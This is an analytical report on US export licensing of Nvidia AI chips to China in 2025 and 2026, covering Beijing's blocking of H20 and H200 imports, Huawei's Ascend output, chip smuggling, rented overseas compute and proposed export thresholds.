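Howard Lutnick and David Sacks argued that selling China good enough chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. Chinese companies tried to buy the chips, but their government kept out most of the H20s in 2025 and most of the H200s in 2026. American officials had not planned for Beijing to block the purchases.

### Beijing's campaign against the H20

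On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said it could sell the H20 again, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company over alleged security flaws in the chip. It cited calls in the US Congress for exported chips to include location tracking, and claims that Nvidia could shut its chips down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such "backdoor", and the regulator published no evidence of one. Members of Congress had in fact proposed location tracking, which would help Washington detect diverted chips but also give Beijing a publicly defensible reason to refuse them.

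TechRadar's *China could move away from Nvidia AI chips quicker than expected* reports that by late July the internet regulator and the industry ministry were also telling companies to halt new H20 orders. It says they were reacting to Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, which Chinese officials found insulting. The remark may have affected the timing, but it can hardly explain why Beijing was still restricting a much better chip more than a year later.

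Beijing then widened the campaign. In September, regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Customs officers stepped up checks for Nvidia chips at major ports in October.

Beijing's response kept H20 sales low. Nvidia sold $60 million of H20s under the August licences, or about 5,000 chips at roughly $12,000 each, compared with reported orders for 1.33 million in early 2025. Nvidia had plenty of H20s left over from the April block, so a shortage does not explain the difference.

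According to TechRadar, Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance hesitated to switch fully away from Nvidia because its chips performed better, and DeepSeek delayed its R2 model after trouble training it on Huawei's Ascend chips. Chinese developers therefore depended on Nvidia in the way Lutnick had in mind, but their government was willing to make them switch despite the delays and weaker performance.

### What Washington licensed

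For most of 2026 the public knew only that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200. Kessler said in July that the department had given Congress a confidential list of applications. On 19 November Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the records under a power in the 2018 export control act.

Exporters had asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives the exact figure in its title. The total includes AMD chips, so it is not a count of H200s. Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Temsilciler Meclisi, Çin'e yapay zeka çipi ihracatına yönelik lisans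 bilgilerini yayımladı* says that the approvals run to 11 May 2026 and lists requests by company. The row for other buyers in this table is calculated by subtraction.

| Buyer | Chips requested | Chips approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 948,950 | 75,000 | 8% |
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 | 100% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 | 100% |
| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 | 100% |
| Other buyers | About 2.25 million | About 608,000 | 27% |
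| Total | About 3.4 million | 879,868 | 26% |

BIS evidently set some limits, at least for Alibaba. The requests are only a rough measure of demand, because several distributors may have applied to fill the same order and buyers who expect rationing tend to ask for more than they need. Even so, Chinese companies wanted many American chips.

If all the approved chips were H200s, their combined TPP would be:

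879,868 × 15,832 ≈ 13.9 billion TPP

That is almost twice the computing power of the 600,000 Ascend 910Cs that Huawei reportedly planned to make in 2026. Phillips-Robins had thought the United States could approve a couple of hundred thousand chips without losing much of its lead. BIS approved more than four times that many in about five months.

All four companies named in the table are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. The list mainly restricts their business with the department and does not forbid exports, and some approved buyers were added only after BIS had cleared their licences, as Inquisitr notes. But the listings are in tension with the January rule, which requires exporters to confirm that the chips are not for military use. The House Foreign Affairs Committee also said that Nvidia had asked to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts"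 to help with sales to Chinese companies. The committee's announcement does not accuse these intermediaries of diverting any particular shipment.

BIS kept approving sales after May. In July AsiaOne reported that the latest approved buyers included a unit of ZTE, a telecoms company that pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally shipping American equipment to Iran. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to two people who spoke to The Information, Kessler sometimes told his staff to override other government departments' objections to speed up the H200 approvals. If they are right, slow paperwork in Washington did not keep the chips out of China.

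### How many H200s arrived

EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the records Mast released mark the approvals as "Approved, not shipped". A buyer with an American licence also needed permission from China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission. The agency considered each purchase separately. By May nobody had reported any deliveries.

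On 14 July Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that very few H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) quotes him calling this the "bottom line" for the American people. This was weak reassurance, because his own bureau had approved nearly 880,000 chips. Deliveries were low mostly because of Beijing's decisions, which it could reverse.

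Beijing eased its restrictions slightly that summer. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) recounts a July report in The Information that officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training. The total might be under 200,000, and officials wanted companies to prioritize Chinese chips for running finished models.

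This policy made sense for a government that wanted both good models and a domestic chip industry. Chinese developers would get American chips for the work that Chinese chips did worst, and Huawei would keep most of the market for inference. The policy worked against Sacks's strategy, which depended on Nvidia taking customers from Huawei.

ByteDance and Tencent received the first substantial deliveries in August, about 10,000 H200s each. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, citing the Financial Times, says regulators wanted companies to keep most of their American-licensed chips off the mainland and directed them to Hong Kong. It also says each company was allowed up to 100,000 chips. Alibaba's licences for 75,000 chips fit within that limit, but Tencent's for 150,000 do not, unless some of those are AMD chips.

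Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run the H200s, so the instruction to install them there came close to a ban on using them. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its server and cooling, 100,000 H200s need about 140 megawatts.

By early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to two people cited by AsiaOne. One person said that several major internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and others said that small quantities had reached the mainland through intermediaries. Some Chinese buyers were apparently bypassing Beijing to get chips that Washington had already approved for sale to them.

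On 17 November Nvidia gave the only official sales figure, reported in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). It had sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Using the earlier rough price of $25,000 a chip:

- Chips sold: $2.4 billion ÷ $25,000 = 96,000
- Value of the Hong Kong stock: 600,000 × $25,000 = $15 billion

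Nvidia probably sold fewer than 96,000 chips, since it may have raised its prices to cover the 25% tariff and the total may include other equipment. That is roughly consistent with several companies each receiving 10,000 chips and a few receiving more, but it is far below the Hong Kong stock. Nvidia may still own most of those chips and count a sale only when a customer accepts delivery. In August it was reportedly holding about 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers, which supports this explanation. The estimate of 600,000 could also be too high.

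| Stage | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|
| Exporters requested, Nvidia and AMD | 3.4 million |
| BIS approved by 11 May 2026, Nvidia and AMD | 880,000 |
| Stored in Hong Kong in early November, H200 | 600,000 |
| Beijing was reportedly willing to admit for training, H200 | Fewer than 200,000 |
| Nvidia sold from late July to late October, estimated from revenue | Up to 96,000 |
| Each of several large companies had received, H200 | 10,000 |

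The US government may have gained more from the stockpile than Nvidia has. It collects its 25% duty when the chips enter the United States for testing, before Beijing decides whether to admit them. If all 600,000 chips entered the United States this way and customs valued them at $25,000 each, the duty came to about $3.75 billion.

Nvidia reported total revenue of $115.8 billion that quarter, and the licensed sales made up about 2% of it. The company had sold nearly twice as much to China, $4.6 billion of H20s, in the quarter when the April 2025 block took effect. Sales this small do little to support the argument that Chinese customers fund the next generation of American chips.

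The opponents' warnings had not come true either. McGuire had illustrated the danger with a scenario in which Nvidia sold three million H200s in 2026, and it seems to have sold about 3% of that number by late October. But the low sales are not strong evidence that the decision to sell was safe, because the chips in Hong Kong are a short drive from the mainland and Washington has no obvious way to keep them out if Beijing decides to let them in.

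### Nvidia's halt in November

Kress, then acting chief executive, announced the $2.4 billion and said on the same call that Nvidia was "no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China". She said the company's forecast for the next quarter included no sales of them. She did not explain why shipments had stopped or say whether the halt was permanent.

With hundreds of thousands of unsold H200s stuck in Hong Kong, Nvidia had no need to send more. It also had political reasons to stop. Jensen Huang had resigned five days earlier, amid the Megaspeed scandal. Harvey Jones, the new chair of the board, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The board had also set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls. Nvidia might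 have stopped for either reason, so the halt is weaker evidence of Beijing's intentions than the months of withheld permits before it.

Huang's return as chief executive on 23 November brought no visible change. Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026) mentions the board's assurance that he posed no national security risk, but no plan to resume sales. In his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, he still argued that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology. He also said that America should get the most advanced chips first and in the largest numbers, and that Nvidia would comply with whatever policy the government chose. By early December there were no reports that H200 shipments had restarted.

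### Why Beijing refused

The simplest explanation is that the US could not use chip sales to make China dependent on American chips because Beijing was determined to avoid that. China was pursuing self-sufficiency in chips years before the first American controls on AI chips. It turned away the H20 and then rationed the H200, even though the H200 is several times as powerful.

Chinese demand for H200s was strong, so weak demand was not the problem. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier, according to one person cited by AsiaOne. Eight chips at $25,000 each would cost $200,000. The rest of the server and higher memory prices account for some of the gap, but buyers would not pay this much if Huawei could readily supply a substitute. This suggests that H200s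 would mostly have added to China's computing power, as the sale's opponents argued, because Huawei was not meeting existing demand.

The lock-in argument assumes that whoever would bear the burden of switching away from Nvidia also decides whether to switch. In China, developers bear much of that burden, but the state makes the decision. US officials could therefore be right about how attached Chinese programmers are to Nvidia's software and still be wrong about what China will buy.

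The other explanation is that Washington made self-sufficiency urgent. Beijing had wanted its own chips for years, yet by Huang's figures Nvidia still had 95% of China's advanced AI chip market in 2022. The United States then cut off one Nvidia chip after another, including three that the company had designed to comply with American rules. Because BIS could also revoke the H200's licence, even officials in Beijing with no special commitment to self-reliance could see a risk in building on the chip.

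This account fits the timing, but so does a simpler explanation. Chinese chips were a poor substitute for Nvidia's in 2022, so even a government fully committed to replacing American chips might have let companies keep buying them until Huawei had a usable alternative.

After refusing the H20, Beijing spent most of the following year keeping H200s out. That makes McGuire's view that the refusal was a negotiating tactic look less persuasive, although Beijing could have been holding out for Blackwells.

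The first two explanations both suggest that the H200 sale was unlikely to produce the dependence Sacks wanted, but they differ on whether anything else could have. If Beijing would always have refused, Nvidia lost a market to the controls that it was going to lose eventually. If the controls turned a distant goal into an urgent one, the United States gave up some influence over China to slow it down. The second possibility also matters outside China, because governments such as India's may draw the same lesson from seeing Washington cut off a customer.

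Chinese budgets and procurement orders from before October 2022 would help to settle this if they were specifically for AI chips, not the chip industry in general. Deadlines for replacing Nvidia that predate the controls would support the first explanation, while substantial funding and firm deadlines that appeared only afterwards would support the second. If, once a Chinese rival is ready, Beijing is just as quick to push out foreign suppliers that have never threatened to cut China off, American restrictions were probably not the main cause.

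Import permits could provide a better test of Beijing's motives over the next few years. If Beijing wants self-reliance for its own sake, it should admit fewer American chips as Huawei's output grows, whatever Washington does. If it is worried about being cut off, it should buy less after new restrictions and more after a long period of reliable supply. So far its behaviour fits self-reliance better, since it let in almost nothing until August 2026 even though Washington loosened its policy in July 2025, December 2025 and January 2026. But a year of looser licensing after three years of bans is not a long period of reliable supply, so Beijing may still be worried about being cut off.

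A large order for weaker chips may soon provide more evidence. In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export limits, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. That is almost fifteen times Nvidia's licensed H200-generation sales in its third quarter. If each card scores just under the main limit of 4,800 TPP, the order could provide as much as 14.4 billion TPP, slightly more than the total for all the chips BIS had licensed by May, assuming those were H200s. The true figure may be much lower, and linking so many weak cards for training would be difficult.

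If Beijing admits these cards, which need no licence, but leaves the H200s in Hong Kong, it may object less to Nvidia than to relying on licences that Washington can revoke. It might also see the cards as less of a threat to Huawei. If it blocks both, fear of losing licences is less likely to be its main motive.

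## What was known about China's chips, models and computing power

Much of the argument about selling chips to China depended on how many chips Huawei could make, and published estimates in 2025 differed by a factor of four. American officials also had to judge how good Chinese models were and how many American chips Chinese companies were already getting from smugglers or renting abroad.

### How many chips Huawei made

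On 12 June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei's capacity for Ascend chips that year would be "at or below 200,000", according to Swarajya. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reports that he also warned against "a false sense of security", because China was catching up quickly.

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, September 2025) called the figure of 200,000 "significantly off the mark" and estimated that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascends in 2025, including 653,000 of the better 910C, up from 507,000 Ascends in 2024. In a 2026 study of Huawei's plans, Epoch AI put the 2025 total at 800,000. It takes some of its data from SemiAnalysis, where Patel works, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

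Kessler may have counted only what Chinese factories could make. Huawei had obtained about 2.9 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's calculations, from TSMC in Taiwan. It bought many of them through another Chinese company, Sophgo, to get around American sanctions. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, reported that every 910B and 910C acquired by the US government and others contained TSMC dies. A 910B uses one die and a 910C uses two, so the stock was enough for:

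800,000 910Bs + 1,050,000 910Cs × 2 = 2.9 million dies

They published this in April 2025, two months before Kessler testified. The TSMC dies probably don't explain the whole difference, though, because SemiAnalysis thought that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, could also produce enough dies for far more than 200,000 chips.

SMIC struggles to make advanced chips efficiently. It cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, so it prints fine patterns in several passes on older machines. TrendForce (2025) said this probably lowers the share of working chips and raises costs.

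### The memory shortage

Patel and colleagues thought a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limited Huawei more than SMIC did. HBM consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor, and a 910C needs eight stacks. BIS announced controls on the better kinds of HBM on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until 31 December. Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China between those dates, bringing the country's stockpile to about 13 million, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

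Once the stockpile ran out, Huawei would depend mainly on CXMT, a Chinese memory maker that was only starting to produce HBM. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make about two million stacks in 2026:

2,000,000 ÷ 8 = 250,000 Ascend 910Cs

It estimated that Huawei could make more than five million with unlimited memory. SMIC's factories could therefore plausibly produce the "few million" that White House officials reportedly expected in December 2025, but the limited supply of memory makes that figure far too high.

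Huawei did better in 2026 than SemiAnalysis had forecast, partly by using worse memory. Epoch AI's central estimate is 1.5 million chips:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which probably use a slower kind of memory that CXMT already made in large quantities
- 430,000 Ascend 910Cs, with stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM
- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs, with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 Ascend 950DTs, with smuggled HBM

The figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM is close to SemiAnalysis's forecast. Its analysts had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei instead designed the 950PR for the stage of inference when a model reads the user's prompt, which requires a lot of arithmetic but less memory bandwidth.

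Huawei also made the new chips smaller. The two dies in a 910C measure about 665 square millimetres each, and those in a 950 about 400. Defects are scattered across the silicon, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. In a simple model:

Share of good dies = e^(−defects per cm² × area in cm²)

If there were 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a number chosen only for illustration, 26% of the larger dies and 45% of the smaller ones would work. But smaller dies do less arithmetic. The 950 performs 2,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits, which gives it a TPP of 8,000, a third below the 910C's 12,032. An official who tracked only the TPP of Huawei's newest chip would therefore have seen a decline in 2026 and missed that the number of chips produced nearly doubled.

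Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same TPP. Huawei's 2026 output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. If all the chips were H200s, the licences that BIS had approved for China by May 2026 would provide about as much computing power as Huawei's output for the year.

*Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months, but admitted that supply still could not keep up with demand.

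### How CloudMatrix makes up for weak chips

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which attracted wide attention in April 2025, competes with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. TechRadar's *No Nvidia?* gives the two systems' speeds in petaflops, and the other ratios come from SemiAnalysis.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia rack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Petaflops at 16 bits | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
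| Memory capacity | | | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | | | 2.1 |
| Electricity | | | 4.1 |

Huawei's chips are weaker, but its system uses enough of them to deliver 1.7 times as much computing power. It also uses 4.1 times as much electricity, or about 2.5 times as much per calculation.

The hard part is getting 384 chips to work as one machine. Nvidia links 72 chips with copper cables inside a single rack. Huawei spreads its chips over 12 racks, with four more racks of switches that let any chip exchange data with any other. Copper doesn't carry fast signals well over that distance, so Huawei uses optical fibre, with 6,912 transceivers that convert signals between electricity and light. In 2022 Nvidia announced a similar system with 256 H100s but never put it into production because it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Huawei had more reason to accept these drawbacks because it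 could not buy better chips and because, according to SemiAnalysis, China has added generating capacity since 2011 equal to that of the entire US grid.

CloudMatrix therefore eases one shortage but worsens the shortage of HBM. Each system has 384 chips that need eight stacks of HBM each, or 3,072 in total, so the two million stacks that SemiAnalysis expected from CXMT in 2026 would be enough for only about 650 systems. Huawei's next system will connect up to 8,192 chips. Epoch AI points out that these chips cannot all communicate at full speed at once, so the system's performance will depend heavily on software that keeps most of the traffic between neighbouring chips.

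### What DeepSeek's cost figure covered

Many people took DeepSeek's R1, released on 20 January 2025, as proof that a Chinese company could build a leading model for under $6 million. That figure comes from DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on V3, R1's base model:

2.788 million hours of H800 time × $2 an hour = $5.576 million

The $2 is an assumed rental price. The cost figure covers V3's final training run but excludes earlier research and experiments, staff, the purchase of chips, and the extra training that turned V3 into R1. It is a useful measure of how much computation one successful run needed, but a poor guide to the cost of building a company that can carry one out.

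DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s for the run. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 116,000 of them before BIS restricted the chip in October 2023, so the run used less than 2% of China's H800s.

### Why people read R1 in opposite ways

Critics of the export controls said R1 showed that the controls had failed. *Global Compute and National Security*, a CNAS report (Egan 2025), says R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 and came out just over four months later. DeepSeek built R1 with a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with American rules. If 2,048 such chips are enough, export controls could prevent a run of this size only by keeping out nearly every chip.

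Supporters of the controls replied that R1 followed a familiar trend. Egan cites research showing that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months:

Computation needed after t months = original amount × (1/2)^(t/8)

After two years, a developer needs only an eighth as much computing power to achieve the same performance. American companies can use these efficiency improvements too, and with more chips they can train better models, run more experiments and serve more customers. Supporters of export controls could also cite the DeepSeek chief executive's complaint about chip bans.

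The trend explains why V3 was cheaper than older models better than it explains how soon R1 followed o1, since four months of progress saves only about 29% of the computation. Egan says many people believe DeepSeek trained on o1's answers, a method called distillation, or picked up OpenAI's know-how informally. If so, the gap was small partly because ideas spread easily, which chip controls cannot stop.

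The two sides judged the controls by different goals. R1 is strong evidence that controls cannot keep China from matching abilities American companies already have, but weak evidence about whether controls slow China's progress or limit how many people can use its models. R1 was also a poor test of the 2023 rules, because DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that were legal before those rules took effect.

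DeepSeek's trouble with R2 gave the supporters better evidence that access to good chips still mattered. Even with help from Huawei's engineers, the company could not complete a training run on Ascend chips, and it went back to Nvidia.

Comparisons of Chinese and American models show no clear widening of the gap between them. In June 2025 Sacks put the gap at three to six months, roughly the interval between OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. A month later Egan expected it to widen as the controls took effect. In 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which scored close to the latest models on benchmarks, according to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*. Late that year the best Chinese models were still some months behind. These comparisons are rough, because results vary by test and companies don't release every model they build.

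A steady gap could mean that computing power matters less than supporters of the controls think, or that Chinese developers were getting American chips despite the controls.

### How much computing power China has

ChinaTalk added up China's AI chips in 2026, counting those that Chinese companies rented abroad.

| Source | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
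| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

If the central estimates are right, China had roughly an eighth of the world's computing power, and about half of that came from chips that were smuggled in or located in other countries.

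A second ChinaTalk article worked backwards from the computing power Chinese companies needed to train and run their models, and reached almost the same total. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the result depends on the share of China's chips working at any given moment, which the article puts at 10% to 30%. Changing that share by one percentage point moves the total by about 186,000 H100-equivalents.

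The total also understates China's capacity for inference, because ChinaTalk counts the country's 1.5 million H20s by processing power alone, as 224,000 H100s.

### Smuggled chips

In January 2025 there was no good public estimate of how many chips smugglers had taken to China. A late-2023 CNAS analysis had suggested the number was fairly low. In 2024 newspapers found between 70 and 100 sellers in China, one of whom described an order for 2,000 chips. By mid-2025 CNAS had estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a 90% range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. The Financial Times then reported that smugglers had brought in more than $1 billion of chips between April and July 2025, while the H20 was blocked.

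Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two methods. One starts with known cases and adjusts for undiscovered ones. The other multiplies the number of Chinese sellers by the amount each probably sells.

The known cases add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, but nobody knows what share of smuggling comes to light. Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% reasonable. If every chip in those cases reached China, the total would be:

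- At 80% detection: 300,000 ÷ 0.8 = 375,000
- At 10% detection: 300,000 ÷ 0.1 = 3 million

Epoch AI lowers its estimate because some allegations may be false and some chips may have ended up elsewhere.

Two cases make up most of the 300,000. US prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of selling $2.5 billion of servers to a company that passed most of them on to China. According to the indictment, $510 million worth arrived there in April and May 2025. When the case became public, ChinaTalk raised its smuggling estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

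The other is Megaspeed, the Singapore company, which imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has publicly shown where the other 50,000 are, and Epoch AI's estimate includes the possibility that none went to China. By contrast, the plea deal in a case against a company called Hao Global covers just 1,776 H100s.

China's trade statistics show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia's show only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* says the difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though the figures don't prove what was in the shipments.

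### Huang's testimony

Nvidia had previously said it had no evidence that its chips were being diverted to China. On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He maintained that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

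Huang said Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 because Nvidia's inspectors got the impression that Megaspeed did not want them to look at some boxes. Commerce Department investigators had asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records a month earlier, according to *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026). So the department was already looking into Megaspeed when the administration agreed to release the H20.

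The Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), an interview with McGuire, describes earlier warning signs about Megaspeed. The company became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership moved to a new Singapore company and about three weeks after BIS tightened its rules on Chinese-owned buyers. It had $5.7 million in cash at the end of that year but later bought billions of dollars of chips. Other Nvidia customers reportedly kept supplying it after Nvidia stopped.

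McGuire thought the hearings' most important purpose was to find out how many chips had reached China, and Huang did not give a number. Huang's testimony makes it harder to deny that smuggling happens, but it does not narrow the estimates.

### Chips rented abroad

Americans knew before the Diffusion Rule that Chinese companies were renting computing power. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* on the rule, Patel said that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and other cloud companies. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal in December 2025 that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s in Japan, equivalent to about 34,000 H100s. It adds that many Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have five- to seven-year contracts.

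ChinaTalk estimated the total by adding up known and suspected projects, then allowing for undiscovered ones. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) starts instead from the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. It calculates that nine million were available to rent and attributes about 670,000 of those to Chinese customers, which is a third less than ChinaTalk's estimate and close to the bottom of its range.

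Chinese companies seem more able to use these chips for large training runs than ChinaTalk thought. ChinaTalk was doubtful because of delays in sending data over long distances, but developers can copy their data to a foreign data centre and do the whole run there. Carnegie reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest models in Southeast Asia.

The US government seems to have started tracking these rentals late. The Next Web reports that in 2026, after the decision to allow H200 sales, BIS's enforcement staff were compiling a list of countries where Chinese companies used Nvidia chips remotely.

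### The measures at each decision

The table shows the public evidence around the time of each decision in 2025. Officials may have had better figures from intelligence. A dash means the table gives no new estimate for that date.

| Measure | January | April | July | December | Uncertainty | Did it move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP of Huawei's best chip | 12,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 | Real performance is lower | No |
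| Huawei's best system, petaflops | – | 300 | 300 | 300 | Theoretical peak | New in April, then no |
| Huawei's 2025 output | – | TSMC dies for 1.05 million 910Cs over two years | At most 200,000 | 805,000 | Factor of four | Estimates rose sharply after July; actual output probably grew more steadily |
| Huawei's stock of foreign HBM | 13 million stacks | Falling | Falling | Running low | Smuggled supply unknown | Yes, down |
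| Gap between Chinese and American models | About 4 months | – | 3 to 6 months | – | Depends on the test and on unreleased models | No clear change |
| Smuggled chips | 70 to 100 known sellers | – | 140,000 in 2024, then over $1 billion in three months | – | 20,000 to 800,000 for 2024 | Probably up, especially after April |
| Chips rented abroad | Large contracts, no total | – | – | Tencent's 15,000 B200s, no total | Later range of 600,000 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents | Probably up, but nobody published a count |

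## Proposals to tie chip sales to measured thresholds

Officials justified selling both the H20 and the H200 partly by citing Huawei's progress, but they never said how far a given amount of progress should loosen export controls. Several members of Congress proposed replacing this judgement with a written rule, though only Representative John Moolenaar's rule was based directly on what China could make.

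### The sliding scale

Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, published after the H20 reversal in July 2025, describes the administration as moving towards a "sliding scale", under which Nvidia may sell better chips as Huawei's improve. The Biden administration had instead kept the limit low regardless of what China could make. The weakness of a fixed limit is that Nvidia loses the Chinese market once Huawei's chips exceed the limit, and the Ascend 910C's TPP of about 12,000 was already far above the limit of 4,800.

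Officials described the scale in two ways. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would allow a chip if Huawei had an equivalent, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to stay one step ahead. To apply either version, officials would have to decide:

- whether to compare chips by TPP, memory bandwidth or performance in large systems
- how many chips China must make before they count
- whether a chip with foreign parts counts as Chinese
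- how big a step is

They published no answers. President Trump also suggested a different standard in August 2025, when he floated allowing sales of a Blackwell chip with its performance cut by 30% to 50%. That limit would rise whenever Nvidia improved its best chip, even if Huawei made no progress.

The January 2026 rule on the H200 set fixed numbers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *New AI Chip Export Policy* acknowledges that the rule did not explicitly create a sliding scale, but calls the rule's logic a dangerous precedent. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* notes that no law stopped the administration from extending the policy to Blackwell chips and their successors.

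Rhodium Group argues that a scale that relaxes US controls as Chinese chips improve would give Beijing another reason to support Huawei. Beijing could also show off an impressive chip that it can make only in small numbers, so the scale needs to account for production volume as well as quality. Rhodium expected Washington to keep its controls on chipmaking equipment, which would slow China's progress and so delay the relaxation of chip controls.

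### Moolenaar's rolling technical threshold

In July 2025 Moolenaar asked for a limit on chip exports to China set slightly above China's own chips. He gave the details in a letter to Lutnick on 25 August (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). He proposed letting American companies sell chips that were up to a "marginal improvement" on the most advanced chip China could produce domestically at a commercially relevant scale.

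BIS would set the limit using TPP, performance density, memory bandwidth and the speed of links between chips. Each year the intelligence agencies would assess, with at least medium confidence, how good China's chips were and how many it could make. Moolenaar wanted the same limit to apply to chips that Chinese customers rented from American cloud companies. Those companies would also have to block attempts to train leading models.

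He did not define a marginal improvement or a commercially relevant scale. Suppose the margin is 10%, and take Epoch AI's central estimates for Huawei's 2026 output: 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, 430,000 910Cs and 320,000 950DTs. Both versions of the 950 have a TPP of about 8,000. The permitted chip then depends on the test of volume:

| Test of volume | Best Chinese chip that passes | TPP limit |
|---|---|---|
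| 200,000 a year, foreign memory allowed | 910C | 12,032 × 1.1 ≈ 13,200 |
| 500,000 a year, foreign memory allowed | 950PR | 8,000 × 1.1 = 8,800 |
| 200,000 a year, Chinese memory only | 950PR or 950DT | 8,800 |
| 1 million a year of one model | None | Cannot be set |

Nvidia could meet the higher limit by disabling about a sixth of the H200's processing power, but would have to disable nearly half to meet the lower one. For an unmodified H200 to qualify, the limit would have to be set 32% above the 910C or 98% above the 950s, and it is hard to call either difference marginal.

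Whether a chip passes also depends on which measures are used. The H20 is far below every TPP limit in the table, but its memory bandwidth is 25% higher than the 910C's, so it would fail if the 910C were the reference and a chip had to pass on all four measures. Moolenaar did not say whether a chip would have to pass on all four.

That December, he addressed foreign-made parts in another letter to Lutnick, quoted in a House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) press release. He argued that Huawei's flagship chip, the 910C, had apparently been made in Taiwan and South Korea. On that view, the chip should not count as domestic production, and the limit should be lower.

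### The limit on China's total computing power

Moolenaar worried that China could buy huge numbers of chips just below the threshold, so he proposed capping China's total computing power at 10% of America's, counting both the chips it made and the chips it bought. BIS would refuse licences that took China over the limit.

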